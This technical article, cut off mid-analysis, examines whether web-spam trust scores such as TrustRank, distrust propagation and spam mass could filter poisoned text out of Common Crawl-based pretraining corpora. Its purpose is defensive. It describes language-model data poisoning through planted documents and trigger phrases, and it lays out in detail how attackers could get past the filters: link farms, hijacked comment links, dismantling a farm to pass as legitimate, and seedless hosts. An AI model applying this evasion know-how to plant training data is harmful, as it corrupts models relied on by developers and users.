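# Can link-based trust scores from web spam fighting protect language-model pretraining data?

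## Background: the web graph, web spam and poisoned training data

Link-based trust scores are ratings of websites that a program computes from hyperlinks alone. Search-engine researchers developed them in the early 2000s to fight web spam, which consists of pages and links created to rank higher in search results than their content merits. The best-known method, TrustRank, spreads trust along links from a small set of sites that people have vetted. A companion measure, spam mass, estimates how much of a site's rank comes from spam. Trust scores might also be useful in training language models. Developers train these models on text from billions of web pages, far more than people could check, and anyone who can publish a page can try to get text into the next model's training data. Whether trust scores could keep such text out, or at least help developers pick better text, depends on how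 developers build a training corpus and where that process already uses links.

### From crawl to corpus

A pretraining corpus is the text, mostly from the web, on which a developer first trains a language model. Building one begins with a crawler, a program that fetches pages and collects their links to find more. Many developers start from the archives of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has crawled the web since 2008 and now publishes between two and three billion pages a month. In *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026) trace the open corpora C4, RefinedWeb, Dolma and FineWeb to Common Crawl, along with the web portions of the GPT and Llama models' training data. A 2024 Mozilla Foundation report, cited by Common Crawl (2026), found that 64% of 47 language models used some filtered version of Common Crawl's data. More than 80% of GPT-3's training tokens (the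 word fragments a model processes) came from Common Crawl.

The crawler brings back raw HTML. An extraction program turns it into plain text and, if it works well, drops the menus, headers and footers. Common Crawl's ready-made text files still contain that clutter, according to the slides *Common Crawl* by its engineer Nagel (2023). Hand-written rules then remove documents that are too short, have too many symbols or too few common function words, or are in the wrong language. Deduplication removes copies and near-copies. A quality classifier, a model that scores a document's usefulness for training from its text, then ranks what remains. Most of these classifiers are small and fast because they have to run over billions of documents. The one behind the DCLM corpus learned to separate instruction-style answers and forum explanations from ordinary web text. Finally, the developer decides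 how much to sample from each source or quality tier.

All these filters work on the document's text, so a planted document that reads like good text can pass them. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, found only two signals close to link data in production pipelines: domain blocklists and starting lists of pages gathered from social networks. However, links matter at the first stage, when the crawler chooses what to fetch, and Paris and colleagues point out that no later filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched.

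### The web graph and two ways to score it

The web graph is the network whose nodes are pages, hosts or domains and whose directed edges are hyperlinks. At page level, where every URL is a node, Nagel counts more than 500 billion links to over 25 billion different URLs in an average monthly crawl. Most public work therefore uses coarser versions. A host is one website name, such as en.wikipedia.org, and a domain is the registered name above it, wikipedia.org. Common Crawl builds its host graph by collapsing all the page links from one host to another into a single edge, which it stores as a pair of identifiers without a count of those links. The choice of level matters for trust because all the sites grouped into one node share its rank. In a 2021 domain-level graph from Nagel's slides, blogspot.com was a single node at rank 24, covering more than five million separate subdomains.

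Common Crawl (2017) released its first in-house host graph in May 2017. It now publishes host and domain graphs every month, each built from three months of crawls. The latest listed release covers September to November 2026, and the latest with a published size covers June to August 2026. In that release, the host graph has 235.0 million hosts and 3.1 billion edges, and the domain graph has 119.7 million domains and 2.5 billion edges.

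For most hosts in this graph, a link score rests on only a handful of edges. In the previous release, according to Common Crawl's *Host- and Domain-Level Web Graphs May, June, and July 2026* (2026), 74% of hosts had no outgoing edge, often because the crawler had never visited them and knew them only from a link on another site. Common Crawl's *Web Graph Embeddings* (2026) reports that in a graph of 279.4 million hosts, the 19% with at least eight links accounted for 97.3% of all links. The graph also includes technical links to script libraries and web fonts, which are not endorsements.

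Common Crawl publishes two scores for every node. PageRank, the older of them, was Google's first ranking algorithm. Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* prints a shortened formula for it; the full version is

PR(v) = (1 − α)/N + α · Σ PR(u)/L(u)

where the sum runs over all nodes u that link to v, L(u) is the number of outgoing links of u, N is the number of nodes, and α is a constant, usually 0.85. One can read the formula as the behaviour of an imaginary surfer. With probability 0.85 the surfer clicks a random link on the current page; with probability 0.15 the surfer gives up and jumps to a node picked at random from the whole graph. (On a node without outgoing links the surfer always jumps.) PR(v) is the share of time the surfer spends at v in the long run. A link is thus worth more when it comes from a node that itself ranks high, and less when that node links to many others.

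The random jump, which is the term TrustRank changes, makes PageRank easy to inflate. It gives every node a minimum score of (1 − α)/N whether or not anybody links to it, so a spammer who sets up a thousand sites collects a thousand minimum scores and can pass most of the total on to a single target.

Harmonic centrality works by distance:

H(v) = Σ 1/dist(u, v)

Here the sum runs over all other nodes u, and dist(u, v) is the smallest number of clicks needed to get from u to v. A node that links to v directly adds 1, a node two clicks away adds one half, and a node with no path to v adds nothing. Paolo Boldi and Sebastiano Vigna, whose paper Common Crawl cites for the measure, count paths that arrive at v. Common Crawl's January 2026 post, written for search marketers, instead describes a high-scoring domain as one that can reach many others in few hops. Only Boldi and Vigna's reading makes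 sense as a measure of standing, because anybody can add outgoing links. The post's advice to get a link from a site deep in the web's core also fits their reading.

Suppose a spammer points 1,000 otherwise unlinked sites at a target. The target's harmonic centrality is 1,000. If the target instead has only one incoming link, from a hub to which a million other hosts link directly, the hub adds 1 and the million hosts add one half each, for a total of 500,001. One well-placed link can therefore raise the score far more than many home-made sites. Common Crawl has preferred harmonic centrality since 2017 because it considers the measure harder to game than PageRank. That reason is fair for the thousand sites, but much less so for the link from the hub.

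### Links already decide what the crawler fetches

Common Crawl has used link or search rankings to choose pages for nearly all of its history. According to Nagel's slides, it used PageRank from 2008 to 2012, then lists donated by the search engine blekko, which it adopted partly to avoid spam, and harmonic centrality from 2017. Some selection is unavoidable, since around 2022 a monthly crawl fetched only about three billion of the roughly 25 billion URLs in the crawler's database.

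The main control is a URL budget for each domain, which depends on the domain's harmonic centrality rank. In 2022 a top domain could contribute up to 35 million URLs, with up to 150,000 from any one host. A domain ranked below 64 million, or one new to the crawler, could contribute 1,000 URLs, with at most 800 from one host. Budgets between these extremes followed a logarithmic scale. Allison (2024) asked in *URL seeds?* how the crawl was seeded. Nagel described the same design, a sample stratified by domain in which centrality rank sets the sample size, and said that only weights and thresholds had changed.

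Rank also affects which individual pages are crawled. In a reply to Thrush (2022), in *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*, Nagel explained how the crawler chooses which URLs to fetch. Each URL starts with a page score based partly on its domain's centrality. The crawler adds a little for every day since it last fetched the page, and more if it has never fetched it. It subtracts a little for every day since it last saw a link to the page, and something for past errors. It then drops URLs below a threshold and takes the highest-scoring ones until the host or domain reaches its limit. The crawler therefore fetches pages on central domains repeatedly, but the bonus for unfetched URLs also helps new pages on obscure hosts get fetched.

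It is harder to say how strongly all this shapes the archive. Paris and colleagues fitted a model to 51 crawls from 2020 to 2025 in which some domains appear every time while others come and go. They estimated that the permanent core makes up about 40% of the domain population. They attribute the core to good link position, but concede that the figure reflects both the operator's choices and the durability of the sites. However, Common Crawl warns that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented in its archives, because the crawler obeys robots.txt (the file in which a site tells crawlers what not to fetch) and avoids overloading servers. In Nagel's configuration, it waited at least five seconds between requests to the same host, which allows at most 17,280 requests per host a day. A high rank raises the maximum a domain can contribute, but many large sites contribute far less than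 that.

The rankings change slowly. Ostendorff compared the host ranks in one graph with those in releases up to about 15 months later and found rank correlations between 0.85 and 0.92. Those comparisons stop in mid-2025. Since then the host graph has shrunk from 13.4 billion edges (November 2025 to January 2026) to 3.1 billion, so the check is worth repeating before building a filter on the current data.

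### Ranking high and being present

In October 2017, Common Crawl's crawler ran into a cluster of linked spam sites and fetched 56 million pages from 70,000 domains, 1.5% of that month's crawl. Those pages linked to 2.5 billion subdomains. Common Crawl responded by capping the number of subdomains per domain and using simple rules to spot the worst clusters, such as looking for a low-ranking domain with a suspicious number of subdomains. It did not try to remove all spam. Nagel told his audience that spam is part of the web and "it's ok if some is contained in the data".

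That is a reasonable position for a general archive, but data poisoning makes it harder to defend. Poisoning means planting documents in a training corpus so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants, for instance by producing a certain output whenever a trigger phrase appears or by repeating a false claim as fact.

A spammer needs a high place in a search ranking. Sites compete for the few top places, and a page far down the results earns almost nothing, so a search engine can defeat spam by demoting it without deleting it. A poisoner only needs the text to be in the training corpus. Unless the developer assigns weights, a document from the most obscure host in the crawl counts as much as one from the most famous. The poisoner's success therefore depends on the text's inclusion probability, which is the chance that it survives crawling, extraction and filtering. Poisoning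 experiments have succeeded with as few as 250 documents. In 2022, the crawl budget for a single domain that nobody had ever linked to was four times that number, although the budget is only an upper limit and the crawler still has to find the pages.

A spammer must build or buy links, and anti-spam algorithms look for those links. A poisoner who is content with an obscure site doesn't need links, so leaves no such evidence. But a site that no others link to has no trust. If a developer took text only from hosts above some level of trust, the poisoner would have to earn, buy or steal links as a spammer does, or place the text on a host that already has them. This rule would also exclude honest sites that few others link to.

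Some commercial activity already falls between web spam and data poisoning. According to Common Crawl's January 2026 post, search marketers have begun to track harmonic centrality in the hope of getting their clients into training data, using a free tool that covers about 18 million domains. Most of them are presumably not trying to corrupt a model, but they are learning to influence the measure that determines crawl budgets.

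A developer who had a trust score for every host could exclude all hosts below a threshold. A milder option is to down-weight those hosts, so that their documents enter the training sample less often. If the rate is one in ten, about 100 of an attacker's 1,000 documents get through, and an attacker who knows the rate can write 10,000 to get about 1,000 through. The score could also guide the crawl, as harmonic centrality does today, in which case the text of a distrusted host may never reach the archive.

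In each of these uses, the score may be meant to find text that makes a better model or to keep out an adversary. When developers select text to improve a model, they train on it and measure the model on benchmarks, so average quality matters and a few thousand bad pages among billions hardly affect the result. Keeping out an adversary depends on the worst case, because those few thousand pages may be the whole attack and the attacker can study the score and adapt to it. Success at one job is therefore poor evidence of success at the other. Outsiders may find it hard to plant text on popular, heavily linked shops and portals, but a model may still learn very little from them. Similarly, a classifier that raises benchmark results may accept a well-written poison document.

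## How TrustRank, distrust propagation and spam mass are computed

TrustRank keeps the PageRank calculation but lets the random surfer jump only to sites that people have checked. Distrust propagation starts from known spam and follows links backwards. Spam mass compares an ordinary PageRank run with a run that starts from known good sites. A developer who can compute PageRank on the host graph can therefore compute all of these scores with similar computing resources, but also needs a list of sites that somebody has judged.

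### Trust flows forward from vetted sites

In *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) started from an observation they called approximate isolation: good pages seldom link to bad ones. People who make useful pages have little reason to link to pages built to mislead a search engine. But spammers can post links on unmoderated message boards. They also set up honey pots, which are pages with useful content, such as copies of Unix manuals, that attract honest links and pass the resulting score on to spam through hidden links. Spam pages also often link to good pages, so an outgoing link to a respectable site is no sign of quality.

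The paper uses the word oracle for a person who looks at a page and decides whether it is good (1) or bad (0). The oracle can't check every page, so the algorithm estimates the oracle's answers. Ideally, a page's trust score would equal the probability that the oracle would call it good. For example, of 100 pages with a score of 0.7, 70 would be good. Gyöngyi and colleagues thought this very hard to achieve and also defined more modest goals. One is that pages with lower scores should be less likely to be good. Another is that every page above some threshold should be good, while pages below it may be good or bad. A corpus filter that deletes everything below the threshold goes beyond what this goal supports, because it treats a lack of evidence that a page is good as evidence that it is spam.

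The simplest way to spread trust is to give full trust to every page within a few clicks of a good seed. The paper tests this on an imaginary web of four good pages and three bad ones, in which whoever made good page 4 was tricked into linking to bad page 5. With a limit of two clicks, all the good pages and none of the bad ones get full trust. With a limit of three, page 5 gets full trust too, because of the link from page 4.

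Trust should therefore weaken with distance from the seed pages, and Gyöngyi and colleagues proposed two ways to weaken it. Dampening multiplies trust by a constant β, which is below 1, at each link, so a page one link from a seed gets β and a page two links away gets β². Splitting divides a page's trust equally among the pages it links to. The reasoning is that people who link to only a few pages probably chose them carefully, while a page with hundreds of links probably includes a bad one. A page's trust is then the sum of the shares it receives through its incoming links.

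TrustRank does both at once, with the formula

t = α·T·t + (1 − α)·d

The vector t lists the trust scores, and the matrix T describes the links. T's entry for a pair of nodes (v, u) is 1/L(u) if u links to v and 0 otherwise, where L(u) is the number of outgoing links of u. Multiplying by T splits each node's trust among the nodes it links to, and multiplying by α dampens it. The vector d describes the jumps. If the oracle has approved k seeds, d is 1/k for each seed and 0 for every other node. The calculation starts with t = d and applies the formula repeatedly; the paper used 20 rounds with α = 0.85. Setting d to 1/N for every node gives ordinary PageRank.

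On the seven-page web, the expert inspects pages 2, 4 and 5, approves 2 and 4 as seeds and rejects 5 as spam. The final scores are 0.18 for page 2, 0.15 for page 4, 0.13 for page 5 and 0.12 for page 3. Page 5 outranks page 3, which is good, because the algorithm uses only the expert's approvals. In practice, a developer would delete the sites that the expert had rejected. The problem with page 1 is harder to fix. It is a good page, but it scores 0 because no page links to it.

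### Choosing the seeds

Since experts can inspect only a few sites, the seeds should be sites from which trust can spread to many pages. Gyöngyi and colleagues ranked the candidates by inverse PageRank, which is PageRank computed with every link reversed. A site scores high if it links to many sites that themselves link to many others. Inverse PageRank can miss the best seed set, but finding the set that reaches the most pages is an NP-complete problem that would take too long to solve exactly on a web-sized graph. The researchers also considered choosing seeds by ordinary PageRank, which might cover fewer pages but would favour those that searchers see, an advantage that is less useful to a corpus builder.

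The researchers applied the method to 31 million sites that the AltaVista search engine had crawled by August 2003. The top of the inverse PageRank list was full of spam, because spammers had copied the whole Open Directory, a large catalogue of links edited by volunteers, onto their own sites. The researchers therefore took the top 25,000 sites and kept only the 7,900 or so that at least one major web directory listed. Gyöngyi inspected the first 1,250 of these and accepted 178. An accepted site had to be free of spam and also controlled by an identifiable institution, such as a government body, a university or a company, because the researchers expected such sites to stay good for longer.

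The choice of seeds also affects which parts of the web score well. *Topical TrustRank*, a 2006 paper by Wu, Goel and Davison, found that TrustRank favours communities with many seeds, which tend to be the large communities that web directories cover best. The paper's method sorts the seeds by topic, computes TrustRank separately for each topic and combines the results. This can correct an imbalance between topics, but a community without any seeds still depends on outside links for its trust.

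### Distrust flows backward from known spam

In 2006 Krishnan and Raj, in *Web Spam Detection with Anti-Trust Rank*, used approximate isolation in the other direction. If good pages seldom link to spam, they argued, then a page that links to spam is probably spam itself. Their algorithm, Anti-TrustRank, reverses every link in the graph and runs TrustRank from a seed set of known spam. For a single node the formula is

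D(v) = α · Σ D(w)/I(w) + (1 − α)·b(v)

where the sum runs over all nodes w to which v links, I(w) is the number of incoming links of w, and b(v) is 1/k for each of k known spam nodes and 0 elsewhere. A spam page thus divides its distrust among the pages that link to it. The user can flag every page above a chosen score or take the n pages with the highest scores.

Krishnan and Raj picked their spam seeds from pages with high PageRank. Many pages can reach such a seed within a few clicks, so distrust spreads quickly. The spam found this way also tends to have high PageRank, which makes it the most important spam for a search engine to remove. Finding high-ranking spam helps little against a data poisoner, whose pages may have very low PageRank.

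The inference from "good pages seldom link to spam" to "pages that link to spam are probably spam" depends on how common spam is. Krishnan and Raj tested their method on 18.5 million pages from the .uk domain and counted as spam the 0.28% whose URLs contained telltale words. If that were the true share of spam, and every spam page linked to other spam but only one good page in a thousand did, about a quarter of the pages linking to spam would still be good, because good pages are so numerous. A single link to spam is therefore weak evidence, though the score helps to some extent because a page with many links into a spam cluster collects more distrust than a page with one.

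Kolda and Procopio (2009), in *Generalized BadRank with Graduated Trust*, studied a nearly identical method called BadRank, which they knew from a web page speculating about how Google detected spam. They point out that it can find only spam connected to its seeds. They also note that in the reversed graph, a page without incoming links is a dead end, and score that reaches it is lost. If the random jump redistributes only the remaining score, the total keeps shrinking. In their five-page example, the score of the known spam page falls from 0.033 after 15 rounds to 0.0003 after 45, so whether a page exceeds a fixed threshold depends on when the calculation stops. Their repairs include sending the lost score back to the spam seeds and adding a link from each page to itself.

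### Spam mass comes from two PageRank runs

TrustRank measures how much score reaches a site from good seeds and ignores whatever else the site receives. In 2006 the three TrustRank researchers and Pavel Berkhin proposed spam mass, which compares the score from good nodes with the rest. It relies on PageRank being additive. PageRank starts with random jumps to nodes and then travels along links, so a host's PageRank is the sum of contributions from all the nodes where a jump could land. If we knew which nodes were good, we could add up their contributions and call the rest spam.

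Nobody knows this for the whole web, so the method makes do with a good core, a set of hosts that are known to be good. The first run is ordinary PageRank and gives each host a score p(v). In the second run, only hosts in the core receive jumps, which gives p′(v). The difference is the absolute spam mass, and dividing it by PageRank gives the relative spam mass:

M(v) = p(v) − p′(v)

m(v) = M(v)/p(v) = 1 − p′(v)/p(v)

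If m(v) is 0.9, 90% of the host's PageRank came from outside the core. Some of that came from good hosts missing from the core, so the estimate of spam mass is usually too high. If the core contained only 1% of all hosts, the second run would include only 1% of the jumps, and almost every host would appear to get most of its PageRank from spam.

To correct this, a developer estimates γ, the share of all hosts that are good, and increases the jumps to the core until together they make up that share of the total. The core then represents all the good hosts. If 85% of hosts are good and the core contains 1%, each core host receives 85 times its normal jump. Hosts in or near the core can score higher in the second run than in the first, which makes their spam mass negative. The method treats these hosts as good.

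It flags a host as spam only if the host passes two thresholds:

m(v) ≥ τ and p(v) ≥ ρ

The method sets a minimum PageRank, ρ, because a host with very low PageRank has gained little from link spam, whatever its relative mass. The estimate of relative mass is also unreliable for such hosts, because a single link from the core can change it completely.

### A web of nine hosts

A small example shows how the scores differ. S is a vetted seed and links to A, a legitimate site with open comments. A links to C, another legitimate site, and to X, through a link that a spammer planted in a comment. Three farm hosts, F1, F2 and F3, also link to X. Separately, M links to N, and both are small legitimate sites. There are no other links.

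In this example, α is 0.85, and jumps give each host a score of 1 instead of 0.15/9 to keep the numbers readable. This multiplies every PageRank value by 60 without changing the order. A host without outgoing links passes no score to other hosts.

S has no incoming links, so its PageRank is 1. A has its own 1 plus 0.85 from S, for a total of 1.85. A splits its score between two links, so C gets 1 + 0.85 × 1.85/2 = 1.79. X gets the same 1.79 plus 0.85 from each farm host, for a total of 4.34. N gets 1.85. TrustRank gives the jump only to S, so A receives 0.85, and C and X receive 0.85 × 0.85/2 = 0.36 each.

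The TrustRank run is also the second run for spam mass, with S as the entire core. In the scaled version, S receives a jump of 5 to represent the five honest hosts. For distrust, the jump goes to X, which passes 0.85/4 = 0.21 to each of the four hosts that link to it.

| Host | PageRank | TrustRank from S | Relative spam mass | Relative spam mass, scaled core | Distrust from X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
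| S (seed) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −4.00 | 0.18 |
| A (open comments) | 1.85 | 0.85 | 0.54 | −1.30 | 0.21 |
| C (legitimate) | 1.79 | 0.36 | 0.80 | −0.01 | 0 |
| X (spam target) | 4.34 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| F1, F2, F3 (each) | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| M (small, honest) | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| N (small, honest) | 1.85 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

As intended, the three farm hosts add 2.55 to X's PageRank but nothing to its trust, and a thousand farm hosts would add no trust either. However, the single planted link from A gives X as much trust as C gets from a link that A's owner chose to make. The host graph makes this worse because it records at most one edge from A to each host. X and C would still get equal trust from A if A had a thousand carefully chosen links to C and one forgotten comment linking to X.

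Spam mass separates X from C once the core is scaled. The unscaled estimates are close, at 0.92 for X and 0.80 for C, because a core of one host makes nearly everything look suspicious. Scaling the core moves C to about zero and leaves X at 0.58. But the difference between X and C comes entirely from the farm, so if the spammer took the farm down, X would have the same PageRank, trust and spam mass as C. A poisoner who only wants the text of X in a corpus could do this without losing anything, whereas a spammer would lose most of the rank they need.

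N has the highest possible relative mass, 1.00, although its owner has done nothing wrong. None of its score comes from the core, so scaling the core's contribution still gives zero. The method doesn't flag N only because its PageRank is below the minimum, ρ. With ρ set at 2, the method flags X but not N or the three farm hosts, whose PageRank is even lower than N's.

Distrust propagation identifies the farm hosts, but it penalises A just as heavily for a comment that A's owner did not write. Even S, the vetted seed, gets a distrust score of 0.18 because it links to A. X ranks first only because somebody had already labelled it as spam. It has no outgoing links, so it could not have received distrust from other spam.

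### Repairs that use good and bad seeds together

Kolda and Procopio solve the problem of A by declaring certain sites trusted and deleting their outgoing links before distrust spreads. If A is trusted, the distrust of both A and S falls to zero, and each farm host receives 0.28. Kolda and Procopio also propose a graded version in which a partly trusted site receives a smaller share. Giving A a weight of 0.1, against 1 for each farm host, would cut its distrust from 0.21 to about 0.03. This works only because the farm hosts can receive the rest. If a partly trusted site is the only one linking to the spam, it still receives all of the spam's distrust, as Kolda and Procopio noticed in one of their examples.

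Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Propagating Both Trust and Distrust with Target Differentiation for Combating Web Spam* (2011), objected that TrustRank and Anti-TrustRank both split their scores blindly: a page with one good neighbour and one spam neighbour gives each of them half. In their eight-page example, TrustRank puts one page of a link farm above three of the four good pages, and two more farm pages above two of them. Their method computes trust and distrust side by side. The trust that flows into a page v is multiplied by

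β·t(v) / (β·t(v) + (1 − β)·d(v))

where t(v) and d(v) are its current trust and distrust and β sets the balance between them. Distrust flowing into the page is multiplied by the corresponding fraction with (1 − β)·d(v) on top. A page that already has a lot of distrust thus receives little new trust, and the other way round.

On the nine hosts, with β = 0.5, S as the good seed and X as the bad one, this works very well. X receives no trust. A starts with both trust and distrust, but its trust is larger and reduces the distrust to zero over successive rounds, leaving A with 0.85 of trust. C keeps its 0.36. However, the method needs X to be on the spam list. If nobody has labelled X, it receives no distrust, and the comment on A gives X 0.36 of trust, as before.

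*PageRank optimization applied to spam detection* (Fercoq, 2012) works on individual links instead. In its algorithm, MaxRank, the surfer is penalized for visiting known spam and rewarded for visiting trusted pages. The surfer may ignore any link, but with a penalty that grows with the share of a page's links ignored. Without this second penalty, the best policy would be to cut every link between trusted pages and known spam, and the calculation could not uncover any new spam. This approach suits a site like A, where one link is at fault and the rest of the site is fine. But it also starts from hand-picked good and bad pages, so somebody must first find some of the spam.

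### From host scores to documents

These scores belong to hosts, but a training corpus consists of documents, so each document usually inherits its host's score. Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Hubs or Fringes*, did this with two other link scores computed from Common Crawl's host graph. They identified each document's host from its URL and discarded the roughly 5% of documents whose host was missing from the graph. A trust filter would need a similar rule for hosts that are too new or obscure to appear there. Discarding their documents is the safe choice against an attacker, but it penalises new honest sites.

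The next step is to set a cut-off. The TrustRank formula offers no natural value for it, and Fercoq notes that the boundary between trusted and untrusted pages is arbitrary. Corpus builders often decide how much text they want to keep and let that determine the cut-off. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (Mizrahi et al., 2025) scored documents by their text and by default kept the best 10%, measured in tokens instead of documents so that methods could be compared on equal amounts of text.

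The same procedure works with trust scores, except that all documents on a host have the same score, so the developer keeps or drops nearly every host whole. TrustRank also leaves many hosts tied at zero. In the AltaVista graph, 13.2 million of the 31.0 million sites had no incoming links, so all of them outside the seed set had a trust score of zero. If the hosts with nonzero scores do not hold enough text, the developer cannot use TrustRank to choose among the rest.

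Down-weighting documents avoids a hard cutoff. For spam mass, a natural sampling probability is 1 − m(v), the share of a host's PageRank that comes from the core, with negative masses treated as zero. In the nine-host web with an unscaled core, documents on A would be sampled with probability 0.46, those on C with 0.20, those on X with 0.08 and those on N with 0. Weighting by TrustRank would give C and X the same weight.

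Developers can also combine a host's link score with a quality classifier's score for the document. Badoni and colleagues convert each score s to exp(s − s_max), where s_max is the highest score, and then add or multiply the converted scores. This conversion can easily remove most of the link score's influence. One of their measures, betweenness, counts how often a host lies on the shortest path between two others. The scores they list range from 0.198 for facebook.com to less than 10⁻¹⁹ for some small sites. Applied to those raw values, the formula would give facebook.com a factor of 1, en.wikipedia.org 0.84 and the small sites 0.82. A quality score between 0 and 1 can vary much more, so it would decide nearly every comparison. Trust scores are just as uneven, so a developer who wants them to affect the result should probably convert them to percentile ranks first.

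A host score gives every page on a host the same value, however carefully the developer sets the weights. Ostendorff ran ten classifiers over three million documents from 532,628 hosts and found that differences between hosts accounted for 43% to 62% of the variation in their scores, with the rest due to differences between documents on the same host. A host's reputation therefore helps predict the average quality of its pages but leaves much uncertainty about any single page. Sites with many independent authors are the extreme case. When Gyöngyi and colleagues judged a sample of 1,000 sites by hand, they set aside 22 that hosted personal web pages because they could not call such a site either good or bad. The comment on A raises the same problem. If the spammer writes the poison into the comment itself and the extraction program keeps comments, the text enters the corpus with the full trust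 of A, and the spammer no longer needs X.

The minimum PageRank in the spam mass method causes a different problem. Suppose that each of the nine hosts holds 100 documents, so that 500 are honest and 400 belong to the spammer. These are the results of four possible filters, using the unscaled spam mass:

| Filter | Honest documents kept (of 500) | Spammer's documents kept (of 400) |
|---|---|---|
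| Keep hosts with TrustRank of at least 0.3 | 300 | 100 |
| Remove hosts with relative mass of at least 0.9 and PageRank of at least 2 | 500 | 300 |
| Remove hosts with relative mass of at least 0.9 | 300 | 0 |
| Remove hosts with distrust of at least 0.2 | 400 | 0 |

For a search engine, the filter with the minimum PageRank is the best of the four. It removes the one spam host that had gained a high rank and harms no honest site. The farm hosts stay in the index, but hardly anybody will see them there. In a corpus, their 300 documents count as much as any others. The two filters that remove all the spam succeed only because the spammer built a farm and somebody had labelled X. Poison on a new host with no links to X would receive no distrust, and poison on X without its farm would pass the mass filter along with C.

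Dropping the minimum PageRank would allow hosts like F1 to be labeled as spam, but it would also mislabel hosts like M and N. On the real web this would affect many good hosts, because each of the 13.2 million AltaVista sites without incoming links would have a relative mass of exactly 1 unless it belonged to the core. Gyöngyi and colleagues did not consider it critical to separate good from bad among these sites, because such sites would rank low in search results anyway, but a corpus builder can't rely on that reasoning.

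## What theory says about an attacker who can create sites and links

The spammer in the nine-host web had three farm hosts and one planted link. On the real web, subdomains cost almost nothing, so an attacker could create thousands or millions of hosts and link them to one another in any pattern. Researchers who study reputation systems call such fake identities sybils. Since 2005 they have worked out how much an attacker can gain from sybils under different scores. The gain depends mainly on whether the score starts from vetted sites.

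### Scores that treat all sites alike

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation score is sybilproof. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links, so that renaming the sites would not change any score. It is sybilproof if nobody can improve their position by adding fake identities. Harmonic centrality and PageRank with uniform random jumps are both symmetric, so the result covers both scores that Common Crawl publishes.

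An attacker could copy the whole web under new names, host by host and link by link. A symmetric score must give each copy the same score as its original, so the attacker's copy of the top site ties with the real one. *Improved Distortion and Spam Resistance for PageRank* (Farach-Colton, Goldberg and colleagues, 2018) uses the same construction to show that a spammer can manipulate any ranking that doesn't use trusted sites for free. One of the two halves must hold at least half of the total rank, and that half could be the copy, even though no honest site links to it.

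An attacker can inflate a site's PageRank by adding one host, without copying the web. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time* (Hopcroft and Sheldon, 2008) describes the method and credits Cheng and Friedman with measuring its effect. The site's owner replaces all its outgoing links with a single link to the extra host, called a sybil, which links only back to the site. PageRank's random surfer follows a link with probability 0.85 at each step, so a surfer who reaches the site returns through the sybil with probability 0.85² = 0.7225. Each arrival from elsewhere therefore produces 1 + 0.7225 + 0.7225² + … = 1/(1 − 0.85²) ≈ 3.6 visits on average, compared with one if the site's links led to pages from which the surfer could never click back.

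The impossibility result does not apply to scores that start from seeds. These scores are not symmetric, since swapping a seed with a sybil changes them, and a copy of the web that contains no seeds receives no trust. Cheng and Friedman described a family of such scores based on paths and flows, and gave conditions under which they are sybilproof. Traupman mentions a scheme that uses maximum flow, which treats each link as a pipe of limited capacity and measures how much could flow from a trusted site to the site being scored. Any flow that reaches the attacker's site has to come through links from honest sites, so the attacker gains nothing by adding links among its own sites.

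But a maximum-flow score would make a poor corpus filter, even ignoring the computation needed to find a flow for every site. Because each site's flow is calculated separately, a thousand sybils behind one good link can each receive that link's full flow. No sybil can score higher than that flow, which is enough to protect the top of a search ranking, but all thousand could pass a filter's threshold. A corpus builder needs a score that limits the total trust across all the attacker's sites.

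### The optimal link farm

In *Link Spam Alliances*, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005) worked out which link farm structure gives a target page the highest PageRank. In the best design, every farm page links only to the target, and the target links only to farm pages. All hijacked links, which are links the spammer can obtain on outside pages it doesn't fully control, also point to the target.

Suppose there are k farm pages and the target, with score p, links to all of them. Each farm page has its minimum score of (1 − α)/N plus αp/k from the target. If λ is the score that outside pages direct at the target through hijacked links, then

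p = αλ + (1 − α)/N + αk·[(1 − α)/N + αp/k]

The last term contains α²p, the part of the target's score that goes out to the farm and comes back. Solving for p gives

p = [αλ + (1 − α)(αk + 1)/N] / (1 − α²)

The divisor again comes from the two-click loop. At α = 0.85, dividing by it multiplies everything the target receives by 3.6. A thousand farm pages linking to a target raise its score to 851 times the minimum if the target has no outgoing links, and to about 3,070 times the minimum if it links back to them.

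The formula also implies that, in a graph of 235 million hosts, a hijacked link carrying one millionth of all PageRank raises the target's score as much as about 1,570 farm hosts would. A spammer who can't get the link can build the farm instead.

Spammers can do better still by cooperating. If two targets link to each other instead of to their farm pages, both targets' scores rise. The total for the two farms stays the same, but the farm pages hold less of it. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina calculated the effect for ten farms of 1,000 to 10,000 pages. When every target linked to every other, all ten targets gained, and the smallest farm's target gained most. When the targets formed a ring, the largest farm's target lost score.

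### How much trust can get in

Seeded trust removes the farm pages' minimum scores, because the surfer never jumps to them, but it doesn't remove the loop. In the nine-host web, the farm added nothing to X's trust only because X had no outgoing links. If X links back to its three farm hosts, its trust rises from 0.36 to 1.30, more than the vetted seed's. Each farm host gets 0.37, slightly more than the legitimate site C. The filter with a minimum TrustRank of 0.3 would then keep all 400 of the spammer's documents instead of 100.

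There is a limit, however, and it follows from one line of algebra. An attack edge is a link from a legitimate site to a site the attacker controls. Let F be the trust that legitimate sites direct along all attack edges, and R the total trust of the attacker's hosts. None of these hosts is a seed, so their trust comes either from attack edges or from one another, and the amount they pass to one another is at most R. Every link multiplies trust by α, so

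R ≤ α(F + R), and therefore R ≤ F·α/(1 − α)

At α = 0.85, the attacker's hosts together hold at most 5.7 times the trust that flows in. They reach this maximum if they have no links to the outside and no dead ends. Farach-Colton and colleagues proved a nearly identical bound for a spammer who buys whole sites. Buying a site with rank x yields at most x/(1 − α), or 6.7 times x. This multiplier is larger only because x is measured after the link has cut the incoming trust to 85%, while the first bound counts the trust before that cut. They also showed that their guarantee is close to the best possible for this kind of score.

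In the nine-host web, A has 0.85 of trust and sends half of it towards X, so F is 0.425 and R can't exceed 2.41. The attacker can still choose how to distribute that total:

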